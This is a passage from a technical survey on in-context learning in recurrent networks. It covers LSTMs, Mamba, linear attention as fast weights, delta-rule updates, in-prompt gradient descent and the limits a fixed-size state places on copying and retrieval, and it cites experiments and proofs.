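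The successful direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because on many tasks the researchers could convert the state of an untrained LSTM about as accurately as that of a trained one. An untrained network with many cells tends to give each input history its own state, so a flexible converter can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them. And if a trained LSTM already predicts like the Bayesian program, a converter that recovers the counts will also produce matching outputs. The reverse direction is a stricter test because it involves changing the LSTM's state and measuring the effect on its predictions. The match in that direction was only partial.

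Later work used simpler converters. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports that an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, turns the activations of trained LSTMs and transformers into the hidden-state probabilities that exact Bayesian updating gives. An affine map can do much less computation than a multilayer network, so its success is better evidence of how the LSTM arranges its information. A network can predict well without this arrangement. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a network with hand-chosen weights that solves one such task perfectly without representing the probabilities in linear form.

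Even an affine map can succeed when a network represents only its next prediction, because that prediction also carries some information about the hidden state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) checked for this in Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, by prompting it with sequences from hidden Markov models. For all but one of the processes tested, the model's activations predicted the hidden-state probabilities better than the exact next-token probabilities did. The exception was Mess3, a process with three hidden states also used in the LSTM study. A successful map for Mess3 is therefore poor evidence that a network represents more than its next prediction.

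### How Mamba counts transitions

Researchers have traced such a summary through the individual parts of Mamba. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba-2 models on sequences of zeros and ones from random Markov chains, similar to those that Edelman and colleagues used with transformers. Each chain in effect flips one coin after every 0 and another after every 1, with two new coins for each sequence. As with the transformers, the best prediction comes from counting what has followed the current state, here with a constant $\beta$ added to each count. This is called add-constant smoothing. If all transition probabilities are equally likely in advance, the right value is $\beta = 1$, which gives the coin formula applied separately to each current state.

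A Mamba model with a single layer matched this estimate closely along the whole sequence. A transformer needed two layers, because its induction head depends on an earlier head that copies in the previous token. Mamba has a short convolution that does this job. Before the state update, it mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it. The main part of the layer then computes

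$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t.$$

Here the matrix $H_t$ is the state, and $a_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old state remains. The vectors $\tilde{x}_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ come from the convolution.

Bondaschi and colleagues proved, by constructing the weights, that a simplified version of this layer can compute the estimate exactly. In their construction, $\tilde{x}_t$ marks the current token, $b_t$ marks the previous one and $a_t$ is 1, so each step adds one to the entry of $H_t$ for the latest transition. The vector $c_t$ marks the current token and selects the counts of the tokens that have followed it. The output layer adds $\beta$ to each count and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

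The sequences 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 0 1 1 1 show why the convolution is needed. Both contain three zeros and three ones, so a layer that adds up single tokens would reach the same state after either. But a 0 has followed 1 both times in the first sequence, while a 1 has followed 1 both times in the second. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that the next token is 1 should be 1/4 after the first sequence and 3/4 after the second.

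The experimental results were consistent with this explanation. One-layer models without the convolution failed even with vectors of 1,000 components, while a simplified model that kept the convolution but dropped other features succeeded. Adding a convolution let a one-layer transformer solve the task, and adding a second layer let Mamba solve it without a convolution. When the next token depended on the last $k$ tokens, the convolution had to cover at least $k+1$ tokens.

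The trained weights also resembled the construction. The value of $a_t$ stayed close to 1, the counts for the wrong current state nearly vanished from the output, and the added constant settled near 1. The weights are more direct evidence than a converter trained on the states, because they show where the network writes the counts and how it reads them.

In another test, a special token signalled that the transition probabilities had changed. The trained model set $a_t$ to about 0 at this token, which erased the old counts, and to about 1 everywhere else.

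Mamba can match the best estimate without applying Bayes' rule in full. In one experiment, Bondaschi and colleagues trained it only on chains with transition probabilities between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on chains with probabilities between 0.5 and 1. An exact Bayesian predictor for the training data would never predict a probability above 0.5, however much evidence it received. Mamba's predictions initially differed from the add-constant estimate by 0.378 on average, but the gap fell to 0.007 after 100 tokens and 0.001 after 300. Mamba had learned to base its predictions on counts, which eventually outweighed the assumptions it had acquired in training.

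The convolution matters less in deep language models. Removing it from a Mamba-2 model of about 14.5 million parameters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 27.55 to 30.68. In a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, perplexity rose only from 21.38 to 21.46, perhaps because other layers can perform the convolution's function.

### When the summary becomes too large

Mikulik and colleagues chose prediction tasks that need only a few numbers to summarize the earlier data. Many other tasks need a larger summary. Suppose a network must predict $w^\top x$ for a new $x$, where the hidden vector $w$ has $D$ components. The usual summary is the sums of $x x^\top$ and $xy$ over the examples, which contain 20 separate numbers when $D$ is 5 and 230 when $D$ is 20. The best LSTM of Lee and colleagues solved the smaller problem almost perfectly and did much worse on the larger one. This is consistent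 with the state being too small to hold the larger summary, though a larger summary may also be harder to learn.

For Markov chains, the summary grows exponentially with the number of earlier tokens that matter. If the next token depends on the last $k$ binary tokens, there are $2^k$ possible contexts, each with its own coin. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a recurrent network of any depth, with $d$ numbers in its state and $p$ bits per number, must satisfy

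$$d\,p \;\ge\; 2^k (1 - 3\varepsilon) \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best estimate on long sequences. With an allowed error of 0.1, this means at least about 2,400 bits for $k = 10$ and 2.4 million for $k = 20$. The network needs this much room because it must keep an estimate for every context that might come next, whereas a transformer can search its cache once the context appears. The best known transformer construction needs three layers whose width grows only in proportion to $k$, although the cache itself grows with the text.

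Associative recall allows even less compression, because when the pairs are random and any key may be the query, no summary much smaller than the list of pairs is sufficient. The LSTM of Agarwal and colleagues performed at chance on 16 pairs drawn from 256 possible keys and 256 possible values, getting 0.5 percent right. Specifying the 16 values takes 128 bits, and specifying the keys takes about as many. The LSTM had a width of 128, so even one layer carried 256 numbers (its cell state and hidden state), each with many bits. The state therefore had enough room in this case, but the LSTM failed to learn how to store the pairs so that it could find the right value from its key.

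## Recurrent state as a store of associations

Some recurrent layers are built to store key-value pairs, which the LSTM of Agarwal and colleagues never learned to do. The state of these layers is a matrix, and multiplying it by a key returns the value stored with that key. The state therefore works like a layer of weights that changes with every token. This is still in-context learning because the trained weights, which produce the keys and values, stay fixed.

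### Linear attention as a recurrent network

An attention head without the softmax weights each past value by the plain dot product of its key with the current query. Its output is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} v_s \left(k_s^\top q_t\right) = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} v_s k_s^\top\Big) q_t .$$

The left-hand form compares the query with every past key, so the layer has to keep them all. The right-hand form moves the brackets. Each term $v_s k_s^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix that holds the product of every component of the value with every component of the key. Since the query is now outside the sum, the layer can add up these matrices as the tokens arrive and discard the keys and values:

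$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t .$$

The softmax prevents this rearrangement because it applies an exponential to each query and key jointly. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) replaced the exponential with a product $\phi(k)^\top \phi(q)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function with positive outputs. Their layer also keeps a running sum of the vectors $\phi(k_s)$ to rescale the weights to sum to one. A function $\phi$ that reproduced the exponential exactly would need infinitely many components, so a finite state can only approximate softmax attention. But Katharopoulos and colleagues reported that replacing softmax attention with their layer made generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences.

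Reading the state with the first key shows when retrieval is exact. If the keys have length one, the result is

$$S_t k_1 = v_1 + \sum_{s \ne 1} v_s \left(k_s^\top k_1\right).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other pairs. It vanishes if the other keys are at right angles to $k_1$, which is possible only for a limited number of keys.

### Fast weights

This update is much older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, traced it to a system that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In that system, a "slow" network with ordinary trained weights reads each input $x_t$ and produces two vectors, $a_t$ and $b_t$. Their outer product changes the "fast" weights of a second network, which computes the output:

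$$W_t = \sigma\!\left(W_{t-1} + a_t b_t^\top\right), \qquad y_t = W_t x_t .$$

Here $\sigma$ is an activation function. Removing it and replacing $x_t$ with a separate query turns these equations into linear attention, with $a_t$ as the value and $b_t$ as the key, except for the rescaling that Katharopoulos and colleagues added. Schmidhuber is an author of both the original system and the paper that traces linear attention back to it, but readers can check the equivalence from the equations.

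Outer-product memories go back further, to Steinbuch's work in 1961 and Hebb's 1949 account of learning in the brain. The designers of these early memories decided in advance which patterns to associate. According to Schlag and colleagues, the 1991 system was the first in which a network learned by gradient descent how to change another network's fast weights. In the title of his March 1991 report, as listed in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), Schmidhuber called fast-weight memories "an alternative to recurrent nets". Researchers now usually class linear attention as a recurrent network, because its fast weights are a state that passes from one step to the next.

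### The delta rule

Linear attention has a weakness as a memory because its update adds each new key-value pair regardless of what the memory already returns for that key. Schlag and colleagues replaced this update with the delta rule, an error-correcting method that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. The layer reads the state with the new key, then writes only the difference between the new value and the value it read.

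The rule follows from gradient descent on the squared error of recall. For the pair $(k_t, v_t)$, this error and its gradient with respect to the state are

$$L_t(S) = \tfrac12 \left\| v_t - S k_t \right\|^2, \qquad \nabla_S L_t = -\left(v_t - S k_t\right) k_t^\top .$$

One step against the gradient, with step size $\beta_t$ and starting from $S_{t-1}$, gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t\right) k_t^\top .$$

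*Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers* (2025) describes the value as the target, the key as the input and $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. Schlag and colleagues call $\beta_t$ the write strength. The layer computes it from the current token and keeps it between 0 and 1. If the key has length one, a full step ($\beta_t = 1$) makes the memory return exactly $v_t$ for that key, while a half step ($\beta_t = 0.5$) moves the recalled value halfway to $v_t$.

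To compare the two rules, suppose the first key is $(1, 0)$ with value 2, and the second is $(0.6, 0.8)$ with value 1. Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Since the values are single numbers, the state has one row. It starts at zero, so after the first pair it is $(2, 0)$ under either rule.

Reading this state with the second key already gives 1.2, because the keys overlap. The additive rule still adds the full value of 1, so the memory then returns 2.2 for the second key. The delta rule compares 1.2 with the desired value of 1 and adds $-0.2$ times the key to the state.

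| Rule | State after both pairs | Recall for first key (correct value 2) | Recall for second key (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Delta, full step | (1.88, −0.16) | 1.88 | 1 |

The delta rule fits the second pair exactly but makes recall of the first slightly inaccurate. The state $(2, -0.25)$ would return both values exactly, and repeating the two pairs would move the state towards it. After a second round, the recall for the first key is 1.96.

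The rules differ more when a key receives a new value. Suppose the first key appears again, now with the value 5. The additive memory returns 7.6 for it, which is the sum of its old and new values plus interference from the second key. The delta memory replaces the old value and returns 5. But because the keys overlap, this correction also changes the value returned for the second key, from 1 to 2.87.

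Schlag and colleagues tested this kind of replacement with sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys and 20 values. Keys often reappeared with new values, and the network had to return the latest value for a given key. The network learned the task with the delta rule but not with the additive rule. The memory was large enough for all 20 keys, so the additive rule failed because of how it wrote to memory, not because space ran out.

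The difference also grew with the length of the text. When Schlag and colleagues reset the memory for each 384-word segment of Wikipedia articles, the additive rule had a perplexity of 33.0 and the delta rule 31.5. When they carried the memory over between segments, the additive rule's perplexity rose above 260, while the delta rule's improved to 29.4.

*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that correcting errors makes each write depend on what the memory already contains, whereas in linear attention it depends only on the layer's current input. Correcting errors also makes the length of the keys matter more. A step multiplies the recall error by $1 - \beta_t \|k_t\|^2$, so with a full step, a key with a squared length of 3 would double the error and reverse its sign. Later versions therefore rescale every key to length one.

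### Gradient descent on the examples in a prompt

The same memory can also predict outputs for inputs it has not stored. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$ of a linear regression problem and the values are the outputs $y_i$, the state is an estimate of the hidden weights. In the example above, the hidden weights are $(2, -0.25)$, since they fit both pairs. For the new input $(0, 1)$, the correct output is $-0.25$. The delta memory predicts $-0.16$, and the additive memory predicts $0.8$.

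von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one layer of linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. The average squared error of a linear model $W$ over $N$ examples is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \|W x_i - y_i\|^2$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top .$$

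Apart from the factor in front, this is the state of linear attention. The additive rule computes the error on every example at the starting point of zero, so its writes add up to a single gradient descent step. The delta rule computes the error again after each write, so it takes a separate step for every example, which is called online gradient descent.

To test whether training leads to this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, each with a ten-component input and a single number as the answer. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost identical predictions. Averages of the trained and hand-built weights performed equally well, which suggests that training had found the same solution, not just one of similar quality. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context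 Learner* (2023) then proved that, for data of this kind, a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible loss by taking one such step.

These results apply to a narrow setting. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that transformers in practice use softmax, and that the construction assumes each token already combines an input with its answer. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that early layers of a trained transformer can combine the two, but expected their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

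One step of gradient descent is also a fairly weak way to solve a regression problem. If the inputs and hidden weights are standard normal with $d$ components, the best single step leaves an expected squared error of

$$\frac{d(d+1)}{N + d + 1}.$$

In the harder regression problem of Lee and colleagues, which has 20 components and 31 examples, this error is about 8. That is nearly twice the error of their best LSTM and far above that of their transformers and Mamba, so all of these networks must have done something more effective than one step.

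### What a trained Mamba layer writes

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression*, analysed what a single Mamba layer learns when trained on such problems. They proved that training from random weights converges to a layer whose state, after a learned projection, follows

$$h_t = \alpha h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, c\, y_t x_t = h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\left(c\, y_t x_t - h_{t-1}\right),$$

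where $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. The layer's prediction for a new input is proportional to the dot product of that input with $h_t$. Since the average of $y_t x_t$ over random inputs equals the hidden weight vector $w$, the state turns towards $w$ as examples arrive.

Jiang and colleagues call this a variant of online gradient descent, because the state moves a little with each example. But it isn't the delta rule. For this problem, the delta rule would be

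$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \beta_t \left(y_t - h_{t-1}^\top x_t\right) x_t ,$$

which changes nothing when the state already predicts $y_t$ correctly. The trained Mamba layer subtracts a fixed fraction of its whole state and adds the same product $y_t x_t$ whether or not its prediction was right. It is therefore closer to linear attention with gradual forgetting. In a prompt of $N$ examples, the newest counts about twice as much as the oldest. That ratio was not learned, because Jiang and colleagues fixed the rate of forgetting before training to make the proof manageable.

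The guaranteed accuracy is correspondingly modest. The proof bounds the loss, defined as half the squared error, by $3d(d+1)/2N$. For $d = 4$ components and $N = 50$ examples, the bound is 0.6, while always answering zero gives a loss of 2. Four noiseless examples would normally be enough to determine four hidden weights exactly. In simulations of this size, the state became steadily better aligned with $w$, and the loss stayed below the bound for prompts of 4 to 80 examples. The near-perfect regression of Lee and colleagues' deeper Mamba models must have another explanation, and Jiang and colleagues say their analysis does not extend to several layers.

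Their comparison with S4, an earlier state-space model, shows that a recurrent layer must be able to multiply $y_t$ by $x_t$ to use this method. S4 writes to and reads from its state with the same matrices for every token, so it can only add up its inputs in fixed proportions. In Mamba, the current token determines how the layer writes to its state, which makes the product possible.

### Gated networks that learn linear attention

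Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, showed that a recurrent network without a matrix state can learn to build one out of separate units. They studied a simplified network with the update

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda \odot h_t + g^{\text{in}}(x_t), \qquad y_t = D\, g^{\text{out}}(h_t),$$

where each gate $g$ multiplies two linear functions of its input, component by component, and $D$ is a learned matrix. The network can implement linear attention in three steps:

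1. The input gate multiplies each component of the value by each component of the key.
2. Units with $\lambda = 1$ add up these products over time, and units with $\lambda = 0$ hold the current query.
3. The output gate multiplies the stored sums by the query, and $D$ adds up the results.

For vectors of $d$ components, this takes $d^2 + d$ units. When the value matrix is invertible, the network can rewrite keys and values so that the stored matrix is symmetric. It then needs to store only the diagonal and the entries above it, which reduces the total to $d(d+1)/2 + d$ units.

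Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 units to imitate a linear attention layer with $d = 4$. After training, they could remove 86 of the units without changing what the network computed. Of the 14 that remained, ten had $\lambda = 1$ and four had $\lambda = 0$, exactly as in the smaller construction. They also compared the two networks' formulas term by term and found them nearly identical. Matching formulas are much stronger evidence than matching outputs, because they cover inputs unlike those in training.

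The same type of network then learned linear regression without an attention layer to imitate, from 12 examples with three-component inputs and outputs. Its loss was 0.0945, compared with 0.0947 for the best single step of gradient descent, and its formula again matched. So training can lead a recurrent network and a linear attention layer to the same in-context algorithm.

In theory, a single LSTM layer can implement linear attention. Its input gate and candidate content supply the value and key, its cell state adds up their products when the forget gate is held at 1, and its output gate supplies the query. A GRU cannot do this with any number of layers, because it has no suitable way to multiply keys by values. In practice, training didn't find the LSTM construction, and the LSTM imitated the attention layer about as poorly as the GRU.

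Yet the LSTM and GRU both learned regression in context. Given enough parameters, they outperformed one step of gradient descent, even on hidden weights with twice the variance of those in training. The GRU did best of all the networks tested, although it is the least similar to attention. Among variants of another architecture, the linear recurrent unit, those more similar to attention did better. But the GRU result shows that a recurrent network can learn a linear function from examples without storing it the way linear attention does. Zucchet and colleagues did not identify the GRU's method.

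### Why the LSTM rarely forms a matrix

An ordinary LSTM multiplies its input gate by its candidate content one cell at a time. To store an outer product, it needs a separate cell for each pair of components, and training has to find weights that send the right pair to every cell. Keys and values of 64 components each require 4,096 cells. In a layer of this size, about 67 million weights feed the previous output back into the gates, and the construction requires all of them to be zero. Linear attention needs only three matrices, with 12,288 weights in total, to produce its keys, values and queries.

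The LSTM's activation functions make the arrangement even harder. A sigmoid gate outputs only values between 0 and 1, while the components of a value or query can be negative. The network would have to use the nearly linear middle part of the sigmoid and cancel the constant offset this adds. These difficulties probably help explain why Agarwal and colleagues' LSTM failed at associative recall even though its state was large enough.

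The mLSTM cell of xLSTM avoids these difficulties because it is built to write the outer product of a key and a value into its matrix state, so it doesn't have to learn that operation. Its forget gate can weaken old associations to make room for new ones, but the gate is a single number, so it weakens them all equally. Unlike the delta rule, the cell can't replace the value stored under one key without weakening the others.

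### Later changes to the update

Gated DeltaNet combines both kinds of control. As Pari and colleagues give it, the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The gate $\alpha_t$ fades the whole memory, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer corrects the value for the current key. With $\alpha_t = 1$ this is the delta rule. The table applies four updates to the two pairs from the earlier example, with all write strengths and input gates at 1. In the two gated versions, the memory fades by half before the second write.

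| Update | Recall for first key (correct value 2) | Recall for second key (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| mLSTM, without rescaling | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Delta rule | 1.88 | 1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.24 | 1 |

Fading weakens the first association in both gated versions, but Gated DeltaNet still stores the new value exactly. Forgetting hurts here because both pairs are still needed, but it would help if the text had moved on to a new subject.

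Pari and colleagues also gave a trained Gated DeltaNet examples of three linear functions, followed by a few examples that indicated which function it would need. When they gave it the whole prompt again, the write strengths in the last layer varied with the function needed.

Test-time training layers extend the delta rule by replacing the matrix with a small model $f_W$, whose weights $W$ serve as the state. Each token triggers a step of gradient descent on the model's error, for example

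$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W\, \tfrac12 \left\| v_t - f_W(k_t) \right\|^2 .$$

If $f_W$ is a single matrix, this is the delta rule again. If it has several layers, the memory can store a nonlinear relation between keys and values, but the update is no longer linear in the state, which makes parallel training harder.

*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, applies this view to whole models, describing a network and its training as nested learning problems that each compress their own stream of data at their own speed. In this framework, in-context learning happens in the fast inner levels, and pre-training is the same process at the slowest level, with the entire training set as its context. Their model, Hope, lets a layer learn its own update rule and adds memories that change at different rates, so that slower ones can retain what faster ones lose. The framework is useful for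 designing update rules, but it doesn't establish which algorithm a given trained network uses. The GRU in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments learned well in context even though its design included no explicit inner learning problem.

*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) separates storing the examples from answering the question. The model, from the company Pathway, solves visual puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule. Each demonstration updates a recurrent memory while the trained weights stay fixed. The model then works on the question in a second state, which it revises repeatedly while reading from the memory. In one test, the demonstrations showed between two and eight colour substitutions, which the model had to apply to new sequences. It answered all 96 questions correctly. Engdahl and colleagues name linear attention as the simplest special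 case of their memory, but the exact update is proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model adds each association or corrects what it has already stored.

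## The limits of a fixed-size state

A recurrent network's fixed-size state can hold only a limited amount of information, however well the network writes to it. This limit is easiest to calculate for copying, where the network reads a random string of tokens and must then reproduce it.

### The counting argument

With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens, there are $D^n$ possible strings of length $n$. Once a recurrent network has read a string, its output depends only on its state. If two strings lead to the same state, the network writes the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. To copy every string, it needs at least $D^n$ different states, so the state must hold at least

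$$n \log_2 D \ \text{bits}.$$

A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. A state of 1,024 numbers with 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits, enough for at most about 1,050 such tokens.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a bound on accuracy. A network with $|S|$ possible states can copy at most a fraction $|S|/D^n$ of random strings correctly. Each missing bit halves this fraction, so a state that is ten bits too small can copy at most about one string in a thousand. The bound applies to both LSTMs and state-space models. Adding weights does not raise it, because the weights are the same for every string and so cannot record which string the network has just read.

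The limit is looser for ordinary text, which is partly predictable. At a perplexity of 10, a token carries only about 3.3 bits on average, so the same 16,384 bits could in principle hold about 4,900 tokens. Large models also have far bigger states. The state of xLSTM 7B takes up 134.2 megabytes, enough for nearly 70 million tokens at 15.6 bits each. Yet the model averaged only 20 percent on RULER's prompts of 131,000 tokens, a score that limited capacity alone cannot explain.

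A transformer's cache grows with the string, so the bound does not apply to it. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings with a width that grows only with the logarithm of their length. At each step, the transformer takes the last $m$ tokens it has written, finds the same $m$ tokens in the original and writes the token that followed them there. An induction head does the same with a shorter match. The method can fail only if some run of $m$ tokens occurs twice in the original, which has probability below $n^2/D^m$. For 300 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, that probability is below about 20 percent with four-letter matches and about 0.8 percent with five-letter matches.

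### Copying and lookup in trained networks

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. They also trained an LSTM of about 40 million parameters, the largest they managed to train. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers. The LSTM learned to copy shorter strings but never learned to copy strings of 300 letters, even when the researchers scored each letter separately. A 300-letter string contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits, so the LSTM failed because it had difficulty learning to copy, not because its state was too small.

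After training on strings of up to 50 letters, every architecture copied strings of that length perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined more gradually. One transformer stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters. Some of its heads could attend only to the last few tokens, and others could attend to the whole string but had no position information, as in the theoretical construction.

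To check whether this transformer copied by matching, the researchers planted repeated runs of letters in the strings. Repeats of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell with repeats of five or more, as would be expected if the transformer matched about five letters.

The researchers also varied whether the network was shown what to look for before or after it read a string. It had to find a short key in the string and return the letters that followed it, after training on strings of up to 30 tokens. When the key came after the string, the LSTM and Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training, while the transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the key came first, both recurrent networks handled the longer strings perfectly and outperformed some of the transformers. With the key first, the state has to hold only the key and the answer.

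Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments with Mamba showed that language models do not necessarily learn to discard the other entries, even when the key comes first. Jelassi and colleagues trained their networks only on the lookup task, so training favored this strategy much more strongly.

Finally, Jelassi and colleagues compared pre-trained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. The models had from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at the same size. Even so, the smallest transformer was much better than the largest Mamba model at copying passages of natural text, and better at looking up numbers in phonebooks with at least 70 entries. Shuffling the words of a passage, which makes it harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than the transformers. The largest Mamba model could no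 longer copy any shuffled passage of 300 tokens, although the states of the larger Mamba models had enough bits to hold the text.

### Retrieval with intermediate steps

Many language models answer hard questions better when they first write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that this technique cannot make up for a state too small to retrieve the information needed to answer a question.

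Their proof can be pictured as a game for two people. One runs the network over a list of $n$ random bits and gives the other only the final state. The second person can then run the network from that state to request the bit at any position. If the network always answered correctly, the second person could recover the whole list by restarting from the same state for each position. The state must therefore contain about $n$ bits. Generating intermediate steps before answering does not reduce this requirement, because the network computes those steps from the same state.

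The same limit applies to associative recall and to checking whether a token occurred more than a given number of times. A transformer of constant size can do both. Under the theorem, recurrent networks can still retrieve information, but the length of text from which they can do so reliably grows at most in proportion to the size of their state.

Some problems also require retrieval without appearing to. Wen and colleagues used the problem of deciding whether a graph, a set of points joined by lines, is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. A list of bits can be turned into a graph by drawing a point for each bit and connecting it to one hub if the bit is 0 and to another if it is 1. This gives two separate stars. A final line then connects two neighbouring points in the list. This line joins the stars into a tree if the two bits differ and creates a loop if they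 are equal. To decide whether the graph is a tree, a recurrent network must therefore compare those two bits, but its input doesn't identify them until the end.

Wen and colleagues also proved, under a widely accepted assumption about computational complexity, that chain of thought does make recurrent networks more powerful on some other problems. But closing the gap with transformers requires better retrieval, and they analysed two ways to provide it. In one, the network writes a search pattern, and a program inserts the matching piece of the earlier text into the network's input. In the other, a single transformer layer follows the recurrent layers. With either addition and enough intermediate steps, a small recurrent network can in principle solve every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. A search tool that only returns the token after a given token is not enough, because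 it cannot find the token at a given position.

The experiments agreed with the theory. Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and transformers with 0.5 to 2 million parameters on the tree problem, with graphs of 16, 32 and 64 points. Neither architecture solved it without intermediate steps. With those steps, Mamba's accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew, and the transformers stayed ahead. When the models could search the input, all of them had almost perfect accuracy. Mamba with one added transformer layer did about as well as a transformer.

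Researchers tested retrieval from natural language using HotpotQA questions, which require information from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with a Mamba model and a hybrid, both trained to imitate it. All three models could answer the 350 chosen questions correctly from the two relevant paragraphs alone. As the researchers mixed in up to six other paragraphs, Mamba's accuracy fell the most, while the hybrid, which had four attention layers, did much better. All three models stayed accurate when the relevant paragraphs always came last. The difficulty was therefore in retrieving information from among other text, not in the length of the prompt itself.

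### Repeated word pairs in ordinary text

Copying random strings is an unusual task. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much retrieval matters for ordinary language modelling by comparing transformers with gated convolutions, which combine long convolutions with componentwise multiplication. They counted RWKV as a gated convolution because its early version can be computed either as a convolution or as a recurrent network. They trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text.

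The researchers identified tokens that probably required recall. Each was the second token in a pair that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in the training data, with at most 1,250 occurrences. If "Tim Rice" appears early in an article, for example, the model can predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between gated convolutions and transformers. The table gives perplexities for models of about 360 million parameters.

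| Model | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV predicted the other tokens slightly better than the transformer, so its entire disadvantage came from the repeated pairs. Scale did not remove the problem, since a transformer with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity on these pairs than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (2.41 against 3.43).

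The result was surprising because gated convolutions had done perfectly on earlier tests of associative recall. Those tests required only one value per prompt and usually had a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall, which has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and requires the network to return the values for several keys at different positions. Two-layer transformers with a width of 64 solved this task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions reached 90 percent accuracy only when their width at least equaled the sequence length.

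The researchers attributed this to fixed convolution weights. The distance between a key and its earlier occurrence varies from one text to the next, but a fixed filter treats each distance the same way in every text. To test this, they added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution model, but only for tokens that had occurred earlier in the text. At about 360 million parameters, this closed 85 percent of the gap on repeated pairs. Applying attention to random tokens instead made the model slightly worse on these pairs, raising perplexity from 5.98 to 6.17.

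This explanation does not carry over directly to LSTMs or Mamba, whose gates depend on the input. The main experiments included neither.

### State size and parameter count

A network that learns a new task from its context must store what it has learned in its state. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) conclude in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* that the size of the accessible state limits such networks more than their number of parameters does. They use "accessible state" to mean all the memory that can influence the next prediction, which in a recurrent network is the hidden state.

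Researchers created thousands of learning tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the images by a random matrix, which scrambled the pixels, and shuffled the labels. A network then read labelled images one at a time and had to predict the next image's label. With too few tasks, transformers memorised them. Learning a procedure that worked on new tasks required at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough model.

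After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer labelled 74 percent of images correctly and the LSTM 25 percent, where guessing would give 10 percent. On pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data, the scores were 62 and 28 percent. These scores alone don't show whether the LSTM did worse because of its small state or because LSTMs are hard to train. The conclusion about state size does fit the counting argument that extra weights cannot make up for missing memory.

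### Learning a new language from examples

An LSTM outperformed transformers on the hidden Markov text of Xie and colleagues, where the same five concepts recurred throughout training. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead generated each sequence from a new artificial language, and the transformers performed better.

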